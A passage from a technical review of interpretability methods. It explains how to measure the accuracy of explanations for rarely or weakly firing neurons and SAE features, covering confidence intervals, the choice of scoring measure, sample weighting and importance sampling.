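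With 10,000 inputs, the half-width for accuracy is 0.014 however rarely the neuron fires. But high accuracy is weak evidence for an explanation of a rare neuron, since predicting that the neuron never fires is also very accurate. For AUROC, the half-width is 0.03 if half of the inputs contain the concept, but 0.43 if only one in 1,000 does. With one in 1,000, only ten inputs contain the concept, and an observed AUROC of 0.9 is compatible with a true value of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Adding another 10,000 inputs without the concept would leave the half-width at 0.43, because $\rho$ halves as the number of inputs doubles.

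The paper swaps the names of precision and recall relative to the table above, because it treats the concept as the truth and the neuron as a detector for it. (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by the same three researchers and also from 2025, uses the names the other way round.) The paper's formulas for IoU, precision and recall also need correcting, because they use quantities defined as proportions of the dataset, while the derivation in the appendix uses counts. For a neuron that fires on ten of 10,000 inputs, using the proportion (0.001) gives a half-width of about 43 for a measure that cannot exceed 1, while using the count (ten) gives 0.43.

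These bounds are cautious because they have to hold whatever the true value is. For ten hits out of ten, the bound puts recall above 0.57, while the exact interval puts it above 0.69. For 50 out of 50, the figures are 0.81 and 0.93. The exact interval is better when each result is either a hit or a miss. The bounds are more useful for planning a test, or for measures that have no exact interval.

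The simulation score is a correlation, and Yan and colleagues found no simple formula for its error. They estimated the error using artificial data in which the concept was present in 0.2% of inputs. It shrank roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, as it does for the other measures, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

### Choosing the best of many explanations

The intervals above apply only to a single explanation, fixed before the test. If someone tests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score probably reflects luck as well as the quality of the explanation.

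Yan and colleagues correct for this with a union bound. The chance that at least one of $N$ estimates is badly wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so limiting each chance to $\delta/N$ keeps the total within $\delta$. With ten firings, the half-width for recall is 0.43 for a single candidate, 0.51 for the best of five and 0.73 for the best of 1,000. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, but for a neuron that rarely fires it is already large with one. The chosen candidate's true score may also be lower than the best candidate's by up to twice the half-width, since the chosen candidate's estimate may be too high and the best candidate's too low.

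The correction requires a list of candidates fixed in advance, so it suits methods that choose a label from a dictionary. It does not cover methods in which a language model revises its explanation using the test results and the revision is scored on the same test, because the candidates then depend on the test. The simplest solution is to score the final explanation once, on firings not used to write or choose it, though this requires more firings.

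A simulation by Yan and colleagues illustrates how rarity affects the measures differently. They simulated a neuron that was active on 5% of inputs and a concept that was present in only one in 1,000. The neuron fired on 90% of the inputs with the concept, so precision was 0.9 (the measures are named as in the table above), but those inputs accounted for just 1.8% of its firings. They drew 1,000 datasets at each of a range of sizes and recorded the margin of error that contained 95% of the estimates. Accuracy had the smallest errors, and AUROC and precision were much less reliable than IoU and recall.

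The effective sample sizes explain the result. Ten thousand such inputs would contain 500 firings, enough to estimate recall to within 0.06, but only ten examples of the concept, enough to estimate precision only to within 0.43. If a neuron instead fires rarely and has a broad explanation, for example firing on ten inputs when the explanation fits 500, precision is well estimated and recall is not. When both the firings and the inputs that fit the explanation are rare, as with a neuron that fires on one obscure name and is correctly explained that way, there is little data for estimating either measure.

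### Returning several explanations instead of one

When a neuron fires only a few times, several explanations may fit about equally well, and reporting only the best one hides this. Yan and colleagues propose a method called Bootstrap Explanation, which returns a set of candidate explanations. The method creates 100 bootstrap samples. Each is the same size as the original dataset and is made by drawing inputs from it at random with replacement, so some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. The method chooses the best explanation on each sample and counts how often each candidate wins. It then adds candidates to the set, in order of most wins, until together they account for 95 of the 100 samples.

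Yan and colleagues tested the method on vision models with two procedures that choose labels for image neurons, NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, CLIP-Dissect chose its most frequent label for a neuron in 67% of the runs on average, and about three labels covered 90% of the runs. NetDissect was more stable on this model, at 79% and about two labels, but on another model, ConvNeXt-Base, it chose its top label in only 28% of the runs. Labels also changed with the size of the dataset. Across four sample sizes from 100 to 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "signage" twice, "merchandising" once and "slogan" once.

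The method comes with a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right explanation, but 95 of 100 runs does not mean a 95% probability. The bound assumes that the right explanation is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other candidate's by some margin. It also depends on the size of that margin, which nobody knows for a real neuron. If there are 1,000 candidates and the right one leads by 0.1, then by Yan and colleagues' formula a single run needs an effective sample of about 2,100 inputs before the bound on its error falls to 5%. With ten firings, the formula gives no guarantee.

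A more basic problem is that the proof treats the runs as independent trials, when they all draw on the same original dataset. An unrepresentative dataset can therefore bias all of them in the same way. Suppose a neuron responds to surnames in general, but the probing dataset contains only three firings, all on the name of one footballer. About 5% of bootstrap samples will contain none of the three. Most of the others will produce an explanation about the footballer, so the result will look very stable. Disagreement between runs is good evidence that an explanation is uncertain, but when there are only a few firings to resample, agreement is much weaker evidence that it is right.

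The method also takes less work for image labels than it would for explanations written by a language model. CLIP-Dissect computes its activations once and reuses them, so 100 runs added only about 30% to the running time in one test. A language model would have to write a new explanation for every sample, and someone would then have to decide whether "pets" and "cats and dogs" count as the same answer.

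### When to abstain

A sensible procedure is to record the neuron's activations on a large body of text, then count the firings above the stated threshold and the separate documents they come from. Some of these firings go to the explainer, and the rest are left for the test. One can calculate in advance whether enough are left.

To claim that recall is at least 0.8, you need at least 17 test firings, and with exactly 17 the explanation must cover all of them. With only 16, the lower end of the 95% interval is below 0.8 even if the explanation covers every firing. The minimum is six firings for a claim of 0.5 and 36 for a claim of 0.9. With fewer firings than the minimum, no result could support the claim, so there is no point in running the test.

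These minimums assume that the explanation covers every firing. If it covers only 35 of 36, the lower end of the interval falls to 0.85. Under the general bound, estimating recall to within 0.1, whatever its true value, requires 185 firings. For a neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens, that would take about 18.5 million tokens, and more if its firings are clustered.

The next step is to run the subject model over more text, if possible, which requires no calls to an explainer or scorer. Text that resembles the training data is the best place to look, given how many Gemma features that seemed dead fired on the Pile. Searching for documents that fit the explanation would make recall look better than it is, because although the neuron is more likely to fire on them, the explanation already covers most of those firings.

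If there is still too little activity, it is better to give no score. An entry such as "not scored: 4 firings in 10 million tokens" is more informative than a 0 or a blank. Even a count of zero is informative. If a neuron never fires in 10 million tokens, its rate on similar text is probably below three in 10 million, again assuming independent firings. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a simple form of abstention. It excludes features that did not fire at least once in 100,000 inputs and reports the share of interpretable features among the rest. This removes dead features but keeps any that fired only once.

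A softer alternative is to rank neurons by the lower end of an interval instead of the estimate. *RACE* (2026) does this for a different task, measuring how consistently a neuron's contribution agrees with its module's output. A neuron with few observations gets a wide interval and so a low rank. This keeps lucky results off the top of the list, but a low rank can then mean either a bad result or very little evidence. The number of observations therefore needs to appear beside the rank.

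Every reported score should have its interval and firing count next to it. For recall, the exact interval from the table is enough. For a simulation score, one can draw bootstrap samples of the test documents, recompute the correlation on each and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations. If a test has 20 random documents and the neuron fires in only two of them, about 12% of the bootstrap samples will contain no firing and have no correlation. Software that silently discards those samples will report an interval that is too narrow. If there are more than a few such samples, it is better to abstain from reporting a score.

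## Choosing a measure and a sample when the neuron is mostly silent

Testing an explanation on more text makes its score more precise, but this doesn't help if the measure gives almost the same score to a correct explanation and one that is far too broad. Several common measures do this for neurons that rarely fire, because their scores depend mostly on inputs where the neuron is silent, and almost any explanation predicts those correctly.

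### An explanation twice as broad as it should be

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 tokens, and its explanation fits those 100 tokens and another 100 on which the neuron is silent. This gives 100 true positives (TP, tokens that fit the explanation and make the neuron fire), 100 false positives (FP, tokens that fit but don't make it fire), no false negatives (FN, tokens that make it fire but don't fit) and 99,800 true negatives (TN, all the rest).

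| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all tokens | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP) | 0.9995 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 |
| Correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.71 |

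F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU rank explanations in the same order. The correlation is Pearson's formula, simplified for the case where the neuron's activation and the explanation's prediction are both binary.

A perfect explanation would score 1 on all seven measures. This one is wrong half the time when it predicts a firing, which costs it only 0.001 in accuracy and 0.0005 in balanced accuracy. The loss depends on the firing rate:

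| Firing rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Consider the case where a neuron fires on a fraction $\gamma$ of tokens and an explanation fits all of those tokens plus an equal number of silent ones. Compared with a perfect explanation, its accuracy is lower by $\gamma$ and its balanced accuracy by $\gamma / (2(1-\gamma))$. Both losses approach zero as the neuron fires less often. F1 and IoU leave out true negatives, so adding silent tokens that don't fit the explanation doesn't change them. The correlation is $\sqrt{(1-2\gamma)/(2(1-\gamma))}$, which approaches $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, as $\gamma$ approaches zero. A larger sample would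 estimate these values more precisely but wouldn't change them.

Treating a balanced accuracy of 0.9995 as a bad score would be unreliable in practice, because a scorer that wrongly accepts one silent token in 200 lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0025, five times as much as the fault in the explanation does.

Detection scores have the same weakness. If passages are 32 tokens long, about 3% of silent passages contain one of the 100 extra tokens. A scorer that made no mistakes would give this explanation an average balanced accuracy of about 0.98, and with only 20 silent passages per feature, the score would often be 1. EleutherAI expects the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

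Limiting the false-positive rate helps only if the limit is well below the neuron's firing rate. Researchers who train activation probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, sometimes report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that this measure can matter more than AUC (the area under the ROC curve) in high-stakes monitoring. For the neuron above, a 1% rate allows 999 false positives alongside 100 firings, so precision could be as low as 0.09 even with perfect recall.

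### Two tests of a measure

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures to see which reliably penalise explanations that are too narrow or too broad. Some came from earlier studies of neuron explanations, and others were standard statistics that no such study had used.

Both tests start with labels for a concept that describes the neuron well, with a 1 for every input that contains the concept and a 0 for every other input. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes enough random 0s to 1s to double the number of 1s. The neuron's activations stay the same, so a reliable measure should give the altered labels a lower score. After rescaling every measure from 0 to 1, the researchers calculated the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if this share exceeded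 90% on both tests.

The tests used real neurons in eight settings, including hidden and final-layer neurons of image classifiers, units trained to detect features of birds such as wing colour, and final-layer neurons of two GPT-2 models. They also used a simulated ideal neuron whose activations match the labels exactly, at firing rates from about 1 in 2 down to 1 in 10,000. The percentages below are averages over the real neurons.

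| Measure | What it compares | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | As above | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | Like correlation, but without subtracting the averages | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve, traced by varying the cut-off on the explanation's predictions | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | As above | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
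| IoU | As above | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | As above | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | As above | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUC | Chance that a firing input fits the explanation better than a silent one | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | As above | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with the explanation treated as the truth | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
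| Inverse AUC | Chance that an input that fits has a higher activation than one that doesn't | 52.8% | 100% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation on inputs that fit, minus the average on the rest | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | As above | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random | The same on a top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |
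| WPMI | How well firing inputs fit, minus a penalty for common concepts | 95.9% | 58.8% | Unclear |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with the explanation treated as the truth | 99.2% | 95.6% | Unclear |

Inverse AUC appeared as AUROC in the bounds for rare neurons. It penalises the overbroad explanation in the example heavily, giving it 0.75. But an explanation that covers only half of the neuron's firings and nothing else still scores 0.9997.

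The two unclear results have different causes. WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) passes or fails depending on the size of the penalty. Inverse AUPRC failed only when the ideal neuron fired on about half of all inputs, so it should be usable for a mostly silent neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues plot the change in score on the extra-labels test against the ideal neuron's firing rate. At a rate of 1 in 10, nearly every measure still falls when the labels double. As the rate drops, the change approaches zero for accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUC and top-and-random correlation, but levels off well below zero for the five passing measures. They conclude that most failures come from this imbalance between firing and silent inputs. More measures passed on the bird data, where every concept was present in at least 5% of the images.

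Doubling a concept at random may seem artificial, so the researchers also replaced each image class with a real broader concept, the next class up in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from specific to general. The same measures passed, but the failures were less severe. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons, compared with none when the extra labels were random. Real superclasses are probably often more than twice the size of the original class, which would make the fault easier to detect.

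A measure that passes the tests can still do poorly in some cases. On the final layer of one scene classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of neurons in the missing-labels test, while correlation fell for 99%. This is possibly because F1 and IoU depend on a threshold for counting a neuron as firing. If far fewer inputs exceed the threshold than fit the explanation, both measures behave much like precision, which stays the same when random labels are removed.

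Cosine similarity has a different fault in that its score depends on the neuron's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one of the bird models, cosine similarity's result on the known-concept test described below fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures' results did not change. The shift has no functional meaning because the next layer can cancel it. This dependence on the average matters little for an SAE feature that outputs zero almost everywhere, but an ordinary neuron can have a substantial average activation even when it seems silent.

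### Neurons whose concepts are known

The label tests show whether a score falls when an explanation gets worse, but not whether the measure can find the right explanation among many wrong ones. To test this, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts, mostly from the final layers of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation, ranked the pairs by score, and computed the AUPRC of the ranking, which they call meta-AUPRC. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 labels, only 1,000 of the million pairs are correct, so a random ranking scores close to 0. A ranking with all the correct pairs at the top scores 1.

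Correlation had the highest average score across ten settings (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). With top-and-random samples, correlation scored only 0.66, slightly below recall (0.67). On GPT-2 XL, correlation scored 0.999, but 0.77 with top-and-random samples.

Comparing two sets of neurons and labels shows where the difference comes from. The first set contained only the 1,000 final-layer neurons of an ImageNet classifier and their 1,000 labels. The second added 400 neurons and labels for broader classes.

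| Measure | Specific classes only | With broader classes added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

When no candidate explanation was too broad, all of these measures ranked the pairs almost perfectly. But recall was nearly useless once the list included the equivalents of "dog" and "animal" alongside each breed. An explainer model can write broad explanations, so the right-hand column is closer to ordinary use.

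These results may not carry over to hidden neurons. Training pushes a final-layer neuron to respond to one label and little else, and that label is always on the list of candidates. A hidden neuron may be polysemantic and have no accurate short description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), people judged explanations of hidden neurons in two image models, and the best of five explanation methods reached an average correlation of only about 0.19. A measure that separates correct from incorrect explanations on a final layer may not separate poor explanations from slightly less poor ones on a hidden layer.

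The test also provides little evidence about neurons that fire very rarely. For GPT-2, it used only the neurons for the 500 most common tokens, to get enough positive examples. The label tests did include hidden neurons, but the researchers had to treat the label with the highest IoU as each neuron's "correct" concept, which gives IoU an advantage. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too strongly on the known-concept results, and are more confident in the label tests because the mathematics doesn't depend on the kind of neuron.

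Synthetic data could help compare measures for neurons that rarely fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data from 16,384 known features with set firing probabilities and uses it to evaluate sparse autoencoders. It pairs each learned unit with the known feature that matches it best, then computes precision, recall and F1 for how well the unit detects that feature. It doesn't test explanations, but someone could attach correct and overbroad descriptions to the known features and compare measures at any firing rate.

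### Why top passages favour broad explanations

Top-and-random correlation uses the same formula as ordinary correlation, so its failure must come from the sample. In the label tests, the sample consisted of 25 inputs from the neuron's top 0.2% and 25 random ones. An explanation that covers every firing is right about the top inputs even if it is too broad, so its mistakes can only appear among the random ones. If it wrongly fits one input in 1,000, there is a 2.5% chance that the 25 random inputs include a mistake. If they don't, it gets the same score as the correct explanation.

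This calculation predicts the ideal-neuron results closely:

| Firing rate | Chance that the 25 random inputs include a mistake | Trials in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For a neuron that fires rarely, a top-and-random score therefore roughly measures recall on strong firings. This helps explain why explanations with simulation scores above 0.8 did much worse when Huang and colleagues audited them on other inputs.

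### Weighting the sample back to the full data

Oversampling active tokens does not have to cause this bias. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tokens are active, and the scorer judges all 100 plus 900 of the 99,900 silent ones. The explanation fits 90 of the active tokens and nine of the sampled silent ones. Precision in the sample is 90/99, or 0.91.

But each silent token in the sample represents 111 silent tokens in the full data. The nine false positives therefore represent 999, so precision on the full data is 90/(90 + 999), or about 0.08.

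| | Unweighted sample | Weighted to the full data |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Correlation (yes-or-no values) | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active tokens and the accuracy on silent tokens, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. Weighting therefore leaves it unchanged, and a better sample can't fix its problems.

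For a simulation score, the weights go into every part of the correlation:

$$r_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i (a_i - \bar a_w)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a}_w)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (a_i - \bar a_w)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i w_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a}_w)^2}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of tokens that token $i$ stands for, and the averages use the same weights. The other symbols mean the same as in the unweighted formula.

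This formula can also remove the bias from an existing top-and-random score, but the corrected score may be imprecise. Suppose the sample had the five strongest of 60,000 passages and five random ones from the rest. Each top passage represents only itself, while each random passage represents about 12,000 passages. The corrected score therefore depends heavily on five passages in which a rare neuron probably never fires, which brings back the uncertainty that the top passages were meant to remove.

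Even 900 silent tokens are too few to estimate precision well. Nine false positives out of 900 are compatible with a true false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1.9%, which puts precision between about 0.05 and 0.16. If the explanation had fitted none of the 900, precision could still be as low as 0.21, because a true rate of 0.33% would produce no false positives one time in 20. To show that precision is at least 0.8, the scorer would have to judge about 13,300 silent tokens and find no false positives.

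Weighting also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. A scorer that wrongly accepts 1% of silent tokens would produce nine false positives even if the explanation were perfect, and the explanation would then seem to have very low precision. In the crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured a 13% error rate among paid raters. At that rate, 10,000 random images with ten true examples of a concept would produce about 1,300 false ones. Rereading the nine false positives by hand can show whether the scorer or the explanation is at fault.

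### Getting more from the same number of judgements

Oversampling top passages has mainly practical advantages. It guarantees that the sample contains firings, and it costs much less than judging every input. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having three people judge one explanation on all 50,000 images of their dataset would cost about $600. Judging only highly activating inputs is enough to measure recall.

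The crowd-sourcing study used a compromise called importance sampling, which draws some inputs more often than others and weights them to compensate. The activations are already recorded, so only the judgements about the explanation cost money. The study used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to make a cheap first guess at which images fit the explanation. It then drew image $i$ with a probability proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar c_i + 0.001|$, where $\bar a_i$ is the image's activation and $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's guess, both standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The small constant gives images a chance of being drawn even when the product is zero.

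The revised paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, calls this method Model-Guided Importance Sampling. In the paper's first version, from June 2025, the method needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same error. The final design used 90 images and two raters, cost $0.72 per explanation, and had an expected error of 12% to 16% of the true correlation. Drawing inputs in proportion to their squared activation also did much better than random sampling, and it can be used when no preliminary guess is available.

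The formula can miss an explanation's mistakes when a neuron is nearly silent. If an on-off neuron fires on 1 in 1,000 inputs, has the overbroad explanation from the start of this section, and the quick guesses are all correct, then each firing is about 1,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a silent input that fits the explanation. A sample of 90 inputs would have only about a 9% chance of including any of the explanation's mistakes. The study tested the formula on image neurons with more gradual activations and explanations chosen for their high correlation, so it would not have revealed this problem.

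For such a neuron, it is safer to draw a fixed number of inputs from each of three groups: inputs on which the neuron fires, silent inputs that a filter that takes little compute marks as possible fits, and the remaining silent inputs. In the example with 999 false positives, suppose the filter marks 1,200 silent tokens, including all 999. If the scorer judges 300 of these and accepts 250, the estimated precision is 0.08, with an interval of about 0.079 to 0.087, much narrower than the interval from 900 random silent tokens. The remaining silent tokens still need their own sample, in case the filter misses some fits.

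EleutherAI also took difficult silent examples from passages that activate SAE features with directions similar to the one under test. It put the results in an appendix because the approach did not properly account for features that fire together. Such passages can show that an explanation is too broad, but they are not a random sample of silent text, so precision measured on them must be weighted before it applies to ordinary text.

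### Which measure and sample to use

If judging an input costs almost nothing, for example because a keyword search can apply the explanation, it is best to score the full dataset and avoid the sampling problem altogether. Otherwise the choice depends on what the score is for:

| Purpose | Measure | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing explanations of one neuron | Correlation, or F1 with a stated threshold | Firings from the whole range plus silent inputs, weighted |
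| Comparing neurons with different firing rates | Correlation or AUPRC | The same sampling plan for every neuron, weighted |
| Checking whether an explanation misses firings | Recall | Random firings, with no silent inputs needed |
| Checking whether an explanation is too broad | Precision | Mostly silent inputs that might fit, weighted |
| Screening many SAE features cheaply | Recall and false-positive rate, reported separately | Activating passages and as many silent ones as possible |

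For a mostly silent neuron, recall and precision should be reported alongside any single score. An F1 of 0.67 can come from an explanation that covers every firing but is wrong about half of the firings it predicts, or from one that is always right when it predicts a firing but covers only half of them. The first explanation needs to be narrower, while the second needs another clause to cover the firings it misses.

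It can also help to score the parts of an explanation separately. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for rarely firing features in a model that predicts protein structures. Each description named a class of amino acids and sometimes a structural or functional context. The amino acids could be checked from the protein sequences alone, but the context needed independent annotations. The context failed the check in five cases, though two of those had only four and seven firings, too few to be conclusive. Parts that named something absent from the annotations were recorded as unscored. The same method suits a language model feature explained as "the word 'stop' after a negative", because the word may be right and the context wrong.

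Top-and-random scores are still useful for showing, with little effort, that an explanation fails even on the strongest firings, in which case its precision doesn't need checking. A high score only means that the explanation has passed the easier half of the test. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early study of SAE features, reports both random-only and top-and-random scores, so readers can compare the two. A top-and-random score reported alone is best read as evidence about recall on strong firings until the explanations have been scored on a weighted sample.

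## Neurons that fire weakly, and the weak part of a neuron's range

Weighting a sample restores the right share of text on which the neuron doesn't fire, which helps with neurons that fire rarely but not with those that fire weakly. A neuron may fire thousands of times in the test text without its activation exceeding 0.05. Another may reach 8 on a few tokens and stay near 0.3 on many others. A simulation score doesn't reflect either fact, because the procedure discards the neuron's original scale at the start.

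### When even the strongest activation is small

Suppose that, on a passage of four tokens, one neuron's activations are 0, 0.05, 0.01 and 0, and another's are 0, 5, 1 and 0. The second value in each list is that neuron's peak. On the 0-to-10 scale, both lists become 0, 10, 2, 0, so the explainer gets the same prompt for both neurons. Its instructions describe any non-zero number as a sign that the neuron has detected what it responds to, and they don't include the peak in its original units. Correlation doesn't depend on scale either, so the same predictions give both neurons the same score.

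A neuron's importance depends on its output weights as well as the size of its activation. A language model multiplies an ordinary neuron's activation by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream. An activation of 0.05 with output weights of length 100 changes the stream as much as an activation of 5 with output weights of length 1. But if the weights are of similar length across the layer, the maximum contribution of a neuron that peaks at 0.05 is about a hundredth of that of one that peaks at 5, even though explanations of both could score 0.8. The comparison is simpler for SAE features, because developers often fix every feature's output vector at length 1.

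Rescaling also magnifies small fluctuations. If a neuron's activations were pure noise, spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest value over the 3.84 million tokens of the original set-up would be about 0.05, or five standard deviations. Rescaling would turn that value into 10 and give about 30% of all tokens a 1 or more. GPT-4 would receive five passages that each contain a 9 or a 10, and would probably still produce an explanation.

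Testing on new passages exposes an explanation fitted to random activations, since no explanation can predict random numbers. But a real neuron's small changes in activation are not random, and may depend on something regular, such as whether the token follows a line break. An explanation that correctly names the line break could score very well while describing activity that hardly affects the model.

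Clipping negative activations to 0 loses little for a GPT-2 neuron that peaks at 5, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. For a neuron that peaks at 0.05, the discarded part of the range can be more than three times as large as the part that remains. Many newer models, including Llama, compute each activation as a product of two numbers, which can be strongly negative. A Llama neuron that ranges from −6 to 0.05 would look weak after clipping, even though it may be among the most active in its layer.

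If no recorded activation is above zero, the original procedure has no peak to divide by, so it writes 0 for every token. The explainer then receives the same values as it would for a dead neuron.

### What disappears below a tenth of the peak

The same conversion hides weak activations in neurons with a high peak. If a neuron peaks at 8, every activation below 0.8 becomes 0. The simulator then uses an explanation written without any evidence of those activations.

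The final correlation uses the real values, so the weak activations do still count, but not for much. Say the neuron reaches 8 on one token in 10,000, sits at 0.3 on one in 100, and is silent otherwise:

| | Activations of 0.3 | Activations of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all firings | 99% | 1% |
| Share of total activation | 79% | 21% |
| Share of total squared activation | 12% | 88% |

Correlation uses squared differences, so the last row matters most. An explanation that covers every strong firing and no weak ones gets a correlation of 0.94 here, even on the full dataset. Its recall is 1% if "active" means any firing above zero, and 100% if it means above a tenth of the peak. Whether 0.94 is a fair score depends on what the weak firings do.

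### How much of a neuron's effect comes from weak activations

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measures this for ResNet-50, an image classifier. The researchers removed one neuron at a time by setting its activation to 0, and recorded how the model's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They averaged the two changes, each as a fraction of the model's total, to get the neuron's impact on that image. Then they ranked the images by activation and calculated how much of the total impact came from the top of the ranking:

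$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{|D|} |I_k(x_{(j)})|}$$

Here $I_k(x_{(i)})$ is the impact of neuron $k$ on the image with the $i$-th highest activation, $|D|$ is the number of images, and $\beta$ is the fraction of images included. If the neuron had the same impact on every image, the result would equal $\beta$.

| Images included | All layers | First layer | Last block |
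|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

An image in the top 100 has about eight times the average impact, but these images are so few that they account for only 1.5% of the total impact. MILAN explains a neuron from its top 15 images, which account for 0.25%.

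These figures probably overstate the importance of weak activations. The formula adds absolute values, so tiny improvements and tiny losses accumulate instead of cancelling out. Setting an activation to 0 also removes its usual level, not just its variation. If a neuron stays near 0.4 on almost every image, later layers may depend on that constant, and removing it would then have an effect everywhere even though no concept is involved. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this. The result also doesn't transfer directly to SAE features, which are exactly zero on most inputs, so removing them has an effect only on the inputs where they fire. How that effect divides between weak and strong firings would have to be measured separately.

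The paper also has a clear example of weak activations with a different meaning. Neuron 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. An explanation written from its top images leaves out the dogs. (Neuron 140 is more uniform. It responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different strengths.)

The researchers explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts so that the explanation covers the neuron's whole range. The explanation of neuron 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The simulated activation for an image is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the probability that the image contains the concept. The method fits the weights on 70% of the images and uses at most ten concepts per neuron.

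On 10,000 held-out images, with no extra weight on the top images, explanations written as weighted sums of concepts reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. Some of the gain must come from using several concepts instead of one description, regardless of which part of the neuron's range the extra concepts cover. The ablation score rose only from 0.02 to 0.07, out of a perfect score of 1, so the weighted sums still miss most of what the neurons contribute to the output.

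### Writing explanations from strong or from mixed examples

The closest evidence for language models concerns SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* explains over 500 features, using either only the passages that activate them most or passages from across the whole activation range. It scores each explanation on 100 passages that don't activate the feature and 100 that do, ten from each tenth of the feature's activations.

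Explanations written from top passages were better at rejecting passages where the neuron didn't fire, but they missed more of the weak firings. Accuracy dropped towards the weaker tenths for every kind of explanation. It dropped fastest for those written from top passages, which is why they did worse overall. Drawing passages at random from all firings worked about as well as drawing equal numbers from each tenth.

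One feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9b fires most strongly on the word "buffer". The explainer used the feature's top passages to describe it as something that separates or protects one thing from another. Passages from the feature's whole range of firing strengths also included "buffet", "rebuffs", "Buffy" and the goalkeeper Buffon, so the weaker firings seem to follow the spelling rather than the meaning. An explanation that mentioned buffs and Buffy as well as buffers scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the narrower one scored 0.80 and 0.74.

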